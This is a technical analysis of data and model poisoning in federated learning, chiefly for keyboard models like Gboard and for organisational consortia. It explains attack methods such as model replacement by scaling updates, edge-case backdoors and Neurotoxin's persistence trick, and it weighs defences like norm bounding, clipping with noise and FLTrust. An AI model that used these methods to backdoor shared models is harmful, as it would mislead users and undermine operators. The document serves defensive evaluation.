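Malware that can read and write the app's files is more dangerous, because it could see the current model and adapt the false data to it. The sceptics left this attacker out, arguing that anyone with so much access would send false updates instead. But the attacker may not be able to do that if the phone protects the training process better than the stored data. An operator should test against this attacker with a method like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, at its own system's malicious fraction and round size.

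Model poisoning is the right assumption for an attacker who has taken over the phone's operating system, a malicious manufacturer, or fake clients connecting to a server that doesn't check devices. It is also the safer assumption when an operator doesn't know how well its clients protect the training program, since it covers everything that false data could do.

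## How far norm bounding and other cheap defences go

Only the server's checks limit an attacker who can send any update. Norm bounding is one of the simplest. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold $\tau$, then averages as usual.

### The most an attacker can add to a round

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious and all clients count equally. After shortening, no update $\Delta_i'$ is longer than $\tau$, so the malicious clients' part of the average satisfies

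$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i' \right\rVert_2 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \Delta_i' \rVert_2 \le \frac{m\tau}{n}.$$

The attacker reaches this limit when all its clients send the same update of length $\tau$. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, the attacker's share of the weight replaces $m/n$, so the server also has to cap each client's weight.

The harm depends on how far the honest clients move the model in the same round. Their data differ, so their updates partly cancel out. In the table, a round has 10,000 clients, the norm threshold is 1, and the average of the honest updates has length 0.2.

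| Malicious clients | Share of the round | Most they can add | Honest clients' part | Attack relative to honest progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.198 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 56% |

In this example, an attacker who controlled about 17 percent of the clients could cancel all honest progress. Late in training, honest updates have less in common. If their average shrank to 0.05 and the threshold stayed at 1, about 5 percent of the clients would be enough.

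Under norm bounding, the number of clients per round matters much less than it does under plain averaging. With 0.01 percent of clients malicious and 50 clients per round, a malicious client appears about once in 200 rounds and adds at most 0.02 times the norm bound. This averages 0.0001 per round, the same as one malicious client in a round of 10,000. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1 percent of clients malicious, the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference except to model poisoning against plain averaging.

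### When small shifts add up

An attacker who adds 0.01 in the same direction every round could move the model by 10 after 1,000 rounds, which is ten times the threshold. Honest clients normally counteract this shift. If they undo 5 percent of any deviation in each round, the shift stops growing once their correction equals the attacker's push. The shift levels off at 0.002 if 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, at 0.2 if 1 percent are, and at 2 if 10 percent are.

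Honest clients' updates don't counteract model changes that make no difference on their own data, so backdoors on rare inputs can get past the norm threshold. Attackers can also gain by sending updates in the same direction every round, as the fake clients in PoisonedFL did.

Some damage seems to build up even at a small malicious fraction. In the 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the attacker could add up to five times the threshold in total, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding and did not fall under the other two rules. An operator who trains for several thousand rounds, as Google does for Gboard, should therefore be careful with results from runs of 500 or 1,000 rounds.

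### Accuracy and computing cost

In the shorter runs by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm bounding did as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean when up to 1 percent of clients were malicious, and losses were mostly below 1 point. With 10 percent malicious, norm bounding withstood attacks better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about equally well on CIFAR10.

Norm bounding also did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR10, it reached 86.6 percent, the same as plain averaging and the trimmed mean, while Multi-Krum reached 86.2 percent and the median 84.2 percent.

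The rules differ more in how much computation they need. The table applies the paper's growth rates to a round of 5,000 clients and a model with 6.4 million parameters, the size of the largest Gboard model. The step counts are rough because they leave out constant factors.

| Rule | What the server does | Steps per round | Relative to norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Goes through each update once | 32 billion | 1 |
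| Trimmed mean | Sorts 5,000 values for every parameter | 390 billion | 12 |
| Multi-Krum | Compares every pair of updates | 80 trillion | 2,500 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues say that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require too much computation for large production systems. That seems too strong, since a modern data-centre graphics processor can do tens of trillions of simple operations per second and a round takes minutes. Storage is a harder problem, because 5,000 updates take up 128 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. With norm bounding, the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. The bigger obstacle is probably that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

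### Backdoors on common inputs

Norm bounding began as a defence against backdoors, not untargeted attacks. Sun and colleagues tested it in 2019 against their backdoor on handwritten 7s, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. The attacker knew the norm threshold and trained its update to stay within it.

In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a threshold of 5 failed to stop it. By the formula above, the attacker could add at most 0.1 to the average at the lower threshold and 0.17 at the higher one, so a fairly small increase in the threshold was enough for the attack to work.

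Sun and colleagues then kept the threshold at 5 and added a little random noise to each parameter, which weakened the backdoor without much harm to ordinary accuracy. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of this noise, but the graph's label gives it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation was about six times the value on the graph.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment. Without a defence, the backdoor worked about 88 percent of the time after 300 rounds. With a threshold of 5 and added noise, it worked 16 percent of the time. The defence was much less effective on text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time with a threshold of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, a threshold of 15 reduced success to 43 percent, and adding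 noise reduced it to 35 percent. Gboard's models also learn from text, so norm bounding may work less well on a keyboard than it did on digits.

Sun and colleagues warned that attackers might find more effective methods that stay within the threshold. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tried three such methods, including one in which the attacker simulates several future rounds before choosing an update. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 30 selected per round, and CIFAR10 photographs from 100 clients, with 40 selected per round.

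Without a defence, a single client could insert a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits and 100 for the photographs. Norm bounding stopped all three versions of this attack. It also stopped a client that attacked in every round. Without a defence, that client's backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time on the digits and more than 80 percent on the photographs.

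The defence weakened as the attacker gained clients. The digit backdoor hardly ever worked when the attacker controlled up to 6.6 percent of the clients in each round, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7 percent. For the photographs, the success rate stayed low up to 5 percent and was above one half at 50 percent. All these backdoors targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s and green cars, for which honest clients have many correct examples.

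In these tests, data poisoning's success rate was always at least 60 percent of model poisoning's, and in some it was nearly as high. Norm bounding therefore removes much of the advantage of breaking into the training software, so it matters more that data poisoning can reach a large number of phones.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the model, the data and the training settings. A loose one lets attackers in, and a tight one shortens honest updates so much that training slows down. In the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, the useful range was fairly wide:

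| | Too tight | Stopped a client attacking every round | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Photographs | 1 | 5 | 30 |

Honest updates usually get shorter as the model improves, so a threshold that is right at the start can become too loose later. Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the threshold each round to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. On the digits, this gave thresholds between 0.24 and 0.86, which stopped the backdoor without slowing training.

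Attackers can raise the median by reporting false lengths, but they need many clients to move it far. If 10 percent of clients report enormous lengths, the median rises to the 56th percentile of honest update lengths. If 40 percent do, it rises to the 83rd percentile.

A threshold is also useless if a malicious phone can ignore it. That may be possible with Gboard's published algorithm, and secure aggregation would stop the server from checking. Lycklama and colleagues built a system called RoFL that addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Each phone encrypts its update and attaches a proof that the update is within the threshold, and the server rejects any update whose proof fails. The researchers report that RoFL can handle models as large as those in use, but the proofs require extra computation from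 the phones and the server.

### Clipping for privacy

Gboard already shortens model updates and adds noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the finished model.

The guarantee also limits what a malicious client can do, provided that its update stays within the threshold. In the strictest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one client changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the protection, and $m$ clients change it by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, one client can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten clients could make it up to 22,000 times as likely. The formal guarantee is therefore of little use against an attacker with even a few dozen phones.

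The noise itself may still hide an attack. In a simple version of this training, the server adds noise with standard deviation $z\tau/n$ to each parameter of the average, where the operator chooses $z$. Noise from different rounds partly cancels out, but a steady attack doesn't. If honest clients correct neither, the attack is larger than the typical noise in its direction after $T$ rounds by a factor of

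$$\frac{T\,m\tau/n}{\sqrt{T}\,z\tau/n} = \frac{m\sqrt{T}}{z}.$$

With $z = 5$ and one malicious client per round, the attack matches the noise after 25 rounds and is ten times as large after 2,500. Noise therefore protects better against a brief attack than a persistent one.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested clipping and noise together in rounds of 1,000 participants. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 participants (5 percent) in a single round, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, 5 percent would be 325 phones. If 0.1 percent of all phones were malicious, a round that size would include six or seven of them on average.

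Accuracy falls further if each client adds noise to its own update, which is called local differential privacy. In the 2020 repeat of the digit experiment, this protected against the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy to 62 percent, compared with about 90 percent under norm bounding.

### Defences that try to identify attackers

Many newer defences try to detect and discard suspicious updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers usually test such defences in isolation against only a few attacks, and it presents a benchmark that can run 15 attacks against 17 defences. According to its review of the attacks, rules such as Krum and the median cope well with random noise or reversed updates, but later attacks are harder to filter because they stay within the normal variation among honest clients. One of these, inner product manipulation, works because most robust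 rules keep the result close to the honest average without ensuring that it points in the same general direction.

*XFED* presents a recent attack in which each compromised client computes an honest update, then pushes it in a harmful direction. The client judges how far it can push unnoticed by looking at how much the shared model changed between past rounds. The compromised clients never communicate with each other, so defenders can't expose the attack by finding a control server.

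*XFED* reports that when 100 clients all took part in every round, 5 percent malicious clients were enough to break five defences on MNIST: Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed. With 20 percent, the attack lowered accuracy under SignGuard from 95 to 14 percent, barely better than with no defence. Multi-Krum held up better, losing 10 to 22 points across the datasets.

The defences did not include norm bounding on its own. The closest was Clipped-Clustering, which shortens long updates, sorts all updates into two groups and averages the larger group. It lost 80 points on MNIST with 20 percent malicious clients. Norm bounding might have done better, because it doesn't risk discarding honest updates as malicious, but by the calculation above it could also fail at that fraction.

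*XFED* also reports a cross-device test on shoppers' records. The table of results lists 10,000 clients, but the main text describes 50,000, with 1 percent selected per round. With 20 percent of clients malicious, accuracy fell by 40 points under Multi-Krum and 73 under SignGuard. These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. For each of ten aggregation rules, the accuracy without an attack is exactly 0.25 points higher than in the test with 100 clients, and separate training runs would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount ten times.

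The paper disputes the sceptics' view that plain averaging is enough for real systems. But in its tests, 1 to 30 percent of clients are malicious, at least 100 times the sceptics' limit for model poisoning, so the tests don't settle the disagreement.

The most reliable defence in *XFED*'s tests was FLTrust, which held up even with 30 percent of clients malicious. The server keeps a small set of trustworthy examples (100 in these tests), computes its own update from them each round, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. The examples have to be representative. When they heavily over-represented some types of shopper, accuracy fell from 74 to 62 percent. Like the other filtering rules, FLTrust is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

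The next table gives the fractions of malicious clients at which these defences worked and failed. The tests used different data and definitions of failure, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Attack | Still worked at | Failed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Untargeted (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 1% | About 10% |
| Norm bounding | Backdoor on common digits (Lycklama and colleagues) | 6.6% of each round | 26.7% |
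| Norm bounding | Backdoor on common photographs (Lycklama and colleagues) | 5% of each round | 50% |
| Clipping and noise | Backdoor (*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*) | Not reported | 5% of one round |
| Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME, FreqFed | Untargeted (*XFED*) | Not reported | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | Untargeted (Shejwalkar and colleagues; *XFED*) | 1% | 20% |
| FLTrust | Untargeted (*XFED*) | 30% | No failure found |

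All the failures occur at 5 percent or more, which is 50 times the sceptics' limit for data poisoning and 500 times their limit for model poisoning. A large phone system that enforces a sensible threshold therefore has a wide margin against these attacks, but a small system open to fake clients may have none.

### Testing the model and going back

An operator with trustworthy examples could also use them to decide when to restore a saved copy of the model, but this works best against a sudden collapse, which norm bounding already makes unlikely. A loss of 5 points spread over 5,000 rounds is 0.01 points every ten rounds, which may just look like slow progress.

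A small loss in accuracy is also hard to detect with a small test set. With 1,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 83 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a loss of 1 point could easily be chance. With 100,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.12 points.

If the operator has no suitable test examples, it can have phones test the model on their own data and report the results. Malicious phones can report false results, but if every phone counts equally and 1 percent are malicious, they can shift the average reported accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. That could hide a small drop in accuracy but not a collapse.

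Returning to an earlier copy of the model also leaves the malicious clients enrolled. Unless the operator finds them or tightens the threshold, the same damage can build up again when training resumes.

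## Backdoors on rare inputs and backdoors that last

A backdoor on a rare input barely changes overall accuracy, and the attacker has to outweigh only the few honest clients whose data would correct it. Suppose a keyboard model trains on 10 million phones, and one user in 100,000 ever types a certain street name. Only about 100 honest phones have typed the name, while an attacker with 0.01 percent of the phones, the sceptics' limit for model poisoning, controls 1,000, or ten times as many. This ratio is the best case for the attacker, because different words share many of the model's parameters, so other phones may still disturb the backdoor.

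### Replacing the whole model

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Cornell described the best-known early attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. The attacker trains a copy of the shared model, $X$, that works normally but also contains the backdoor. Late in training, honest updates point in different directions and nearly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and send

$$\Delta = \gamma\,(X - w_t),$$

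where $w_t$ is the current model and $\gamma$ is the number by which the server divides each update. The division cancels the multiplication, and the new shared model is approximately $X$. In their main tests, $\gamma$ was 100.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tested backdoors in two models. One made an image classifier label certain cars as birds. The other made a word-prediction model, trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, complete certain phrases with a word the attacker chose, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A single malicious client that sent a manipulated model update in one round brought the backdoor's success to almost 100 percent without reducing ordinary accuracy. Poisoning only the client's training data for one round failed.

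They also tested attackers who took part only when the server happened to select them. On Reddit data, attackers making up 0.01 percent of participants achieved an average backdoor success rate of 50 percent over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 2.5 percent of participants for the same result according to the results section, or 0.5 percent according to the introduction.

The 50 percent is higher than random selection should produce on average. With 100 clients per round, the server has only a 63 percent chance of selecting any of the attacker's eight clients within 100 rounds. Even a backdoor that worked perfectly from the first selection would average about 37 percent. A lucky early selection could explain the difference, but 37 percent would still be a serious failure at the sceptics' own limit.

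These attacks were tested without a defence. They depend on enlarging the malicious update, and norm bounding removes most of that enlargement. With clipping and noise, the attacker needed to control about 5 percent of the clients in a round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement less realistic in practical systems.

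Rare phrases need shorter updates, though, and so fit more easily under a norm bound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed the last word of the trigger and measured the update needed to make the model predict "delicious":

| Trigger | Times its last word occurs in the data | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| "pasta from Astoria is" | 8.6 million | 53.3 |
| "pasta from Astoria looks" | 250,000 | 45.7 |
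| "pasta from Astoria tastes" | 11,000 | 26.7 |

The predicted word matters too. After "is", the common word "amazing" needed an update of length 37.3, and the rare word "palatable" needed 89.5.

### Inputs that honest clients seldom have

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed attacks specifically for rare inputs, which they call edge cases. An input $x$ is an edge case if

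$$0 < P(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$, where $P(x)$ is its probability in the ordinary data. They leave out inputs with zero probability because those are easier to recognise as abnormal.

The attacker builds its dataset as follows:

1. It collects unusual examples and gives them false labels.
2. It runs ordinary examples through a trained network and records the values in the layer before the output.
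3. It fits a statistical model to those values, with one cluster for each class. This gives an estimate of how probable any other example is, so the attacker can discard candidates that are too ordinary.
4. It mixes the edge cases with correctly labelled ordinary examples, so that its update also supports the model's normal task.

Wang and colleagues say the attacks work well when edge cases make up more than half the mixture. Their own attack on handwritten digits used 66 edge cases and 100 ordinary images, or about 40% edge cases, so the proportion may not be critical.

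They tested three versions of the attack. In the data poisoning version, the client's normal program trains on the mixture. In the projected version, the attacker controls training and repeatedly pulls its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one, which keeps the update under the norm threshold. The last version combines this with model replacement. The attacker keeps its model much closer to the shared one during training, then enlarges its update as far as the threshold allows.

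In most of the tests, one attacker took part every ten rounds. The table shows what fraction of clients would have to be malicious for random selection to produce that rate on average.

| Data | False result the attacker wants | Clients per round | Equivalent malicious fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | Southwest Airlines planes are trucks | 10 of 200 | 1% (2 clients) |
| Handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records are 1s | 30 of 3,383 | 0.33% (11 clients) |
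| ImageNet photographs | People in traditional Cretan dress get an unrelated label | 10 of 1,000 | 1% (10 clients) |
| Tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos is negative | 10 of 1,948 | 1% (19 clients) |
| Reddit comments | Sentences about Athens end with an insult | 100 of 80,000, or 10 | 0.1% (80 clients), or 1% (800) |

The main text gives 100 clients per round for Reddit, but the appendix gives 10. The appendix describes the Athens experiment in more detail, so 1 percent seems more likely. Most of these tests therefore assume at least ten times the sceptics' limit for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning.

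### What norm bounding does to edge cases

Wang and colleagues give their success rates only in plots. They report that both projected versions got past norm bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum and two other defences when the attacker carefully tuned the size of its updates. The norm thresholds were 2 for CIFAR10 and the digits and 1.5 for the tweets.

The data poisoning version also succeeded against norm bounding, which only slowed it. This result is more of a problem for the sceptics, because norm bounding is the low-overhead defence they recommend and this attacker doesn't need to control the training software. Krum stopped this version, while Multi-Krum stopped it on photographs but not on tweets.

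Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor on ordinary 7s with a threshold of 3, even though an attacker took part in every round. But the projected attack on Swedish 7s got past a threshold of 2 with an attacker in only one round out of ten. The two studies used different attacks, so the rarity of the inputs may not explain the whole difference.

A further test supports the idea that rarity matters. When honest clients held half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attacks weakened but remained fairly strong. They weakened further when that share rose to 90 percent.

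A defense that filters out attackers can also filter out honest users with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and the aggregation rule Krum never selected an update from any of them. The operator of a keyboard app who used such a rule might stop a backdoor on a minority dialect but would also stop the model from learning that dialect.

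Wang and colleagues found that attacks still worked, though more slowly, even when the attacker took part only once in 100 rounds. With ten clients per round, that corresponds to 0.1 percent of clients being malicious. They mention no defence in this test, and when they selected clients at random, they tested only cases where 0.5 to 5 percent were malicious.

### Whether an operator could find the backdoor

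*Attack of the Tails* also contains proofs that backdoors are hard to rule out. One of them starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make errors. If such changes exist, then under certain conditions a change to the parameters of one layer can produce the same errors on the original inputs. The size of the parameter change is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{E}}{\rho},$$

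where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to an input, $E$ is the number of edge cases and $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples are inside the layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing backdoors is at least as hard as preventing adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem.

However, the condition on the layer is very hard to meet. The proof relies on keeping the layer's output exactly the same for every ordinary example, so the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, one layer would need more than 50,000 neurons. The proof also shows only that harmful parameters exist, not that a few clients could move the shared model to them.

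Another proof shows that checking whether a network ever gives a wrong answer is NP-hard, even for an operator who knows the correct answer for every input. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A backdoor can also be triggered by so small a fraction of possible inputs that searches guided by the model's gradients would almost certainly miss it. For example, a network could behave normally unless the average of its 1,000 input values exceeded 0.75. If each value were a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of that would be less than 1 in $10^{54}$.

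These results make it unrealistic to demand proof that a model contains no backdoor, but some practical backdoors could still be easy to find. An operator could find the Athens backdoor by testing a list of city names, and could block insulting suggestions whatever caused them. A backdoor that recommended one brand of headphones would be harder to find, because its suggestions would look normal.

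### Why backdoors fade

Once an attacker stops taking part, honest training gradually removes most backdoors. Honest updates may change the same parameters for unrelated reasons, or someone's data may contain the trigger phrase with its normal ending. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted early disappear quickly, because the model is still learning common patterns and its parameters change a lot. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

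*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) slows this fading by avoiding the parameters that honest clients change most. A small number of parameters account for most of the length of the average honest update. To find them, the attacker picks the $k$ percent of parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round. It then sets its own changes to those parameters to zero while training its backdoor. With a million parameters and $k = 5$, it would leave 50,000 alone and train the backdoor into the other 950,000.

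Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the last attack until the backdoor's success rate falls below 50 percent. The table gives results for models that predict the next word in Reddit comments. The server used the tightest norm bound that did not slow honest training.

| Trigger and conditions | Length of attack | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
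|---|---|---|---|
| People from a named place | 40 rounds | 11 | 67 |
| People from a named place | 80 rounds | 44 | 197 |
| People of a named skin colour | 40 rounds | 17 | 70 |
| Same, with a little noise | 40 rounds | 13 | 41 |
| Same, attacking every other round | 80 rounds | 11 | 51 |
| Same, with 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 150 rounds | 56 | 154 |
| A single word for skin colour | 80 rounds | 32 | 122 |

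The single-word result is notable because honest clients would normally overwrite a backdoor on such a common word quickly. An attacker who avoids too many parameters has too few left to implant the backdoor effectively. In the test behind the second row, setting $k$ to 45 cut the backdoor's lifespan to six rounds.

Some backdoors hardly faded even without Neurotoxin. On CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, honest clients had almost no data related to the edge cases and erased the backdoor too slowly for Zhang and colleagues to measure how long it lasted. Backdoors also lasted much longer in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, than in the smaller network. Gboard's models are much smaller than GPT-2, with at most 6.4 million parameters.

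The attacker's schedule was much less realistic. The attacker controlled exactly one client in nearly every attack round. For random selection to produce one malicious client per round on average, 10 percent of all clients would have to be malicious in rounds of 10 clients, or 1 percent in rounds of 100. According to *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), earlier work with such schedules assumes that the attacker has compromised enough clients to be sure the server always selects one.

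Zhang and colleagues point out that in their test with 100 clients per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious, or 0.05 percent. But those 150 updates arrived in successive rounds. If 0.05 percent of clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random, a malicious update would arrive about once every 20 rounds over 3,000 rounds. Honest clients would then have far more time to weaken the backdoor while the attacker was still building it.

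The fading of backdoors does not help much against an attacker who never stops poisoning. In a system like Gboard, an attacker who controlled 0.01 percent of the phones would have at least one in about half of all rounds, including the last ones before release. A backdoor's lifespan matters more when the attacker loses its clients, as a botnet customer might if the botnet is shut down, or when the operator finishes training on trusted devices.

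### Lasting backdoors under random selection

*SPA* (2025) reports a longer-lasting attack with randomly selected clients. Three malicious clients attacked during a 100-round period, and the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time for over 900 rounds afterward. The attack makes the network represent the attacker's inputs much as it represents genuine examples of the attacker's target class, so honest training on that class helps preserve the backdoor.

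Three clients can have a lot of influence in a small simulation. If a server selects a tenth of its clients in each round, those three supply about 30 updates in 100 rounds. In the smallest Gboard population, three phones would supply two or three updates, and each would be one of at least 6,500 combined in its round.

*DOPA* (2025) needs only one malicious client. Its backdoor stayed close to 100 percent effective for 2,000 rounds under several defences, and worked for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. The same caution about scale applies. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that honest updates did not dilute after the attack. It treats 10 percent malicious clients as a small number, although that is 100 times the sceptics' higher limit of 0.1 percent.

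Occasional participation may make a backdoor last longer. In tests of surveillance systems, *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that backdoors from sparse, gradual attacks took 250 rounds to settle below 25 percent success, while those from continuous attacks took 53. One sparse attack against plain averaging never settled below 20 percent in the next 919 rounds. This conflicts with Neurotoxin's results, in which attacking every other round shortened the backdoor's lifespan. The difference may come partly from the thresholds, because a backdoor can fall quickly below 50 percent and then remain at 20 percent for a long time.

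### What the attacker gains

The strongest objection to this evidence is that a backdoor on a rare input may not be worth the trouble. In the street-name example, an attacker who bought 1,000 phones at $25 each would spend $25,000 to influence what about 100 of the 10 million users see, which is more than an advertisement would cost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edge-case backdoors are unlikely to affect many people, although the harm may fall mainly on small groups.

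A more common trigger reaches more people but is harder to insert and fades sooner. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that even a single predicted word might change someone's opinion of a brand or a person. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that installs altered firmware on its employees' phones so that typing a rival's name leads to the suggestion "steals from customers". Users would have to type the name and notice the suggestion, and the operator could remove it after the first complaint. But an attacker who wanted to embarrass the operator might need only one screenshot of, for example, a racist suggestion.

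A backdoor on rare inputs is much more useful to an attacker who can supply those inputs. The table compares four applications, the first two based on examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. The rows on fraud and medical imaging are conjecture, because none of these studies tested either.

| Application | Who supplies the input | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
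| Next-word prediction | Other users | Publicity, or damage to a rival | Few people type a rare phrase |
| Recognising road signs | Anyone who can put up a poster | Making cars stop at an advertisement | The attacker needs access to cars that train the model |
| Fraud detection | The attacker | Money from every payment that gets through | The clients are usually banks |
| Medical imaging | Patients and hospitals | False insurance claims, or harm to a patient or hospital | The attacker seldom controls the scan, and a doctor may check the result |

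Fraud detection suits this kind of attack best. A criminal could choose a combination of amount, time and merchant that honest customers almost never produce, then use it at will. A backdoor that worked only 20 percent of the time might still be profitable if failed payments cost little. A single error in medical imaging could do far more harm than a bad word suggestion, but it is less clear how an outsider would profit from it.

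The sceptics have a good argument that attackers have little motive to poison keyboard models, but it doesn't apply to every federated system. The applications where an attacker has the most to gain also tend to have organisations as clients, such as banks or hospitals, so the attacker needs someone inside one of them instead of a collection of hijacked phones.

### Tests at 0.1 percent and below

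For plain averaging with no limit on updates, the Reddit test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is good evidence that 0.01 percent of clients can insert a backdoor. Wang and colleagues' test with one attacker every 100 rounds suggests that edge-case attacks can also work with about 0.1 percent of clients, given enough time. The evidence is much thinner for servers that enforce a norm bound. The strongest is Neurotoxin's result with 0.05 percent of clients, but it depends on attacks in 150 consecutive rounds.

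The formula for norm bounding gives a rough idea of what a more realistic test might find. If a fraction $q$ of the clients in a round are malicious and the threshold is $\tau$, the attacker can move the model by at most $q\tau$ in that round. The next table sums this bound over the rounds of each attack, assuming that all malicious updates point in the same direction and honest clients reverse none of the movement.

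| Attack | Malicious share of each attack round | Attack rounds | Most the attacker can move the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, 10 clients per round | 10% | 40 | 4τ |
| Neurotoxin, 100 clients per round | 1% | 150 | 1.5τ |
| Large phone system, 0.1% malicious | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2τ |
| Large phone system, 0.01% malicious | 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.2τ |

By this estimate, 0.1 percent might be enough for a phrase that honest clients almost never correct, while 0.01 percent looks too small. For a common phrase, most of the early pushes would fade long before round 2,000. The comparison is crude because the threshold depends on the model, which differs between the systems, and because a rare phrase may need less movement than the phrases Zhang and colleagues used.

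Adding noise during training could also affect how long a backdoor lasts. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by 42 percent and the ordinary backdoor's by 26 percent. Neurotoxin lost more because it uses parameters that are otherwise left undisturbed. The test used much less noise than differentially private training normally requires, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would fare against Gboard's differentially private training.

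None of these studies tests backdoors on rare inputs under the combination of random client selection, thousands of clients per round, an enforced norm bound, that much noise, and 0.1 percent or less of the clients being malicious. They also don't test whether people could insert a backdoor under those conditions by typing false text on unmodified phones, which is the attack that needs the least access.

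## Insiders in consortia of organisations

When the clients are banks, hospitals or drug companies, random selection no longer protects the model, because every member takes part in every round. One dishonest member among ten equal ones supplies 10 percent of the updates in each round, and one in a group of five, like the FAITE pilot, supplies 20 percent. A single dishonest company can therefore supply a share of malicious updates that looks implausibly high for Gboard.

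### The arithmetic of a small group

Weighting by data size can make one member much more powerful. If one of $n$ members holds $c$ times as much data as each of the others, its share of the average is

$$\frac{c}{c+n-1}.$$

In a group of ten, a member with three times as much data as each of the others holds 25 percent of the total data, and one with nine times as much holds 50 percent.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) used this kind of weighting to train a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report training the final model on data from 49 hospitals and other sites and on a public dataset. The four largest sites held about a third of the data, an average of about 8 percent each, compared with 2 percent if every site had held an equal share.

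In a larger consortium, each member has less influence, but more members could go wrong. The table assumes, for illustration, that each member has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised during training.

| Equal members | Share of one member | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

The expected malicious share is 1 percent in every row. In a phone system, the server draws new clients each round, so chance deviations from that share partly even out during training, but they don't in a consortium because its members stay the same.

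Very small groups also have fewer defences to choose from. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so a consortium using Krum needs at least five members to tolerate one malicious member. With two members, no aggregation rule can identify which one is malicious.

Some experiments that are unrealistic for phones fit a consortium well. In the Neurotoxin test, for example, an attacker controlled one of ten clients for 40 rounds in a row, enough to move the model by up to four times the norm threshold. FeTS trained for 73 rounds. Over that many rounds, one of ten equal members could move a model by up to 7.3 times the threshold, and it would have no reason to stop before training ended.

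### Why the sceptics set model poisoning aside

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federated learning between organisations. An attacker would have to take over an organisation's training computers and keep control of them long enough to send harmful updates round after round. Professionals maintain those computers, and contracts bind the members. They think a plausible attack would need a strong incentive, such as money, and either several members willing to break their contracts together or one willing to hack and risk prosecution.

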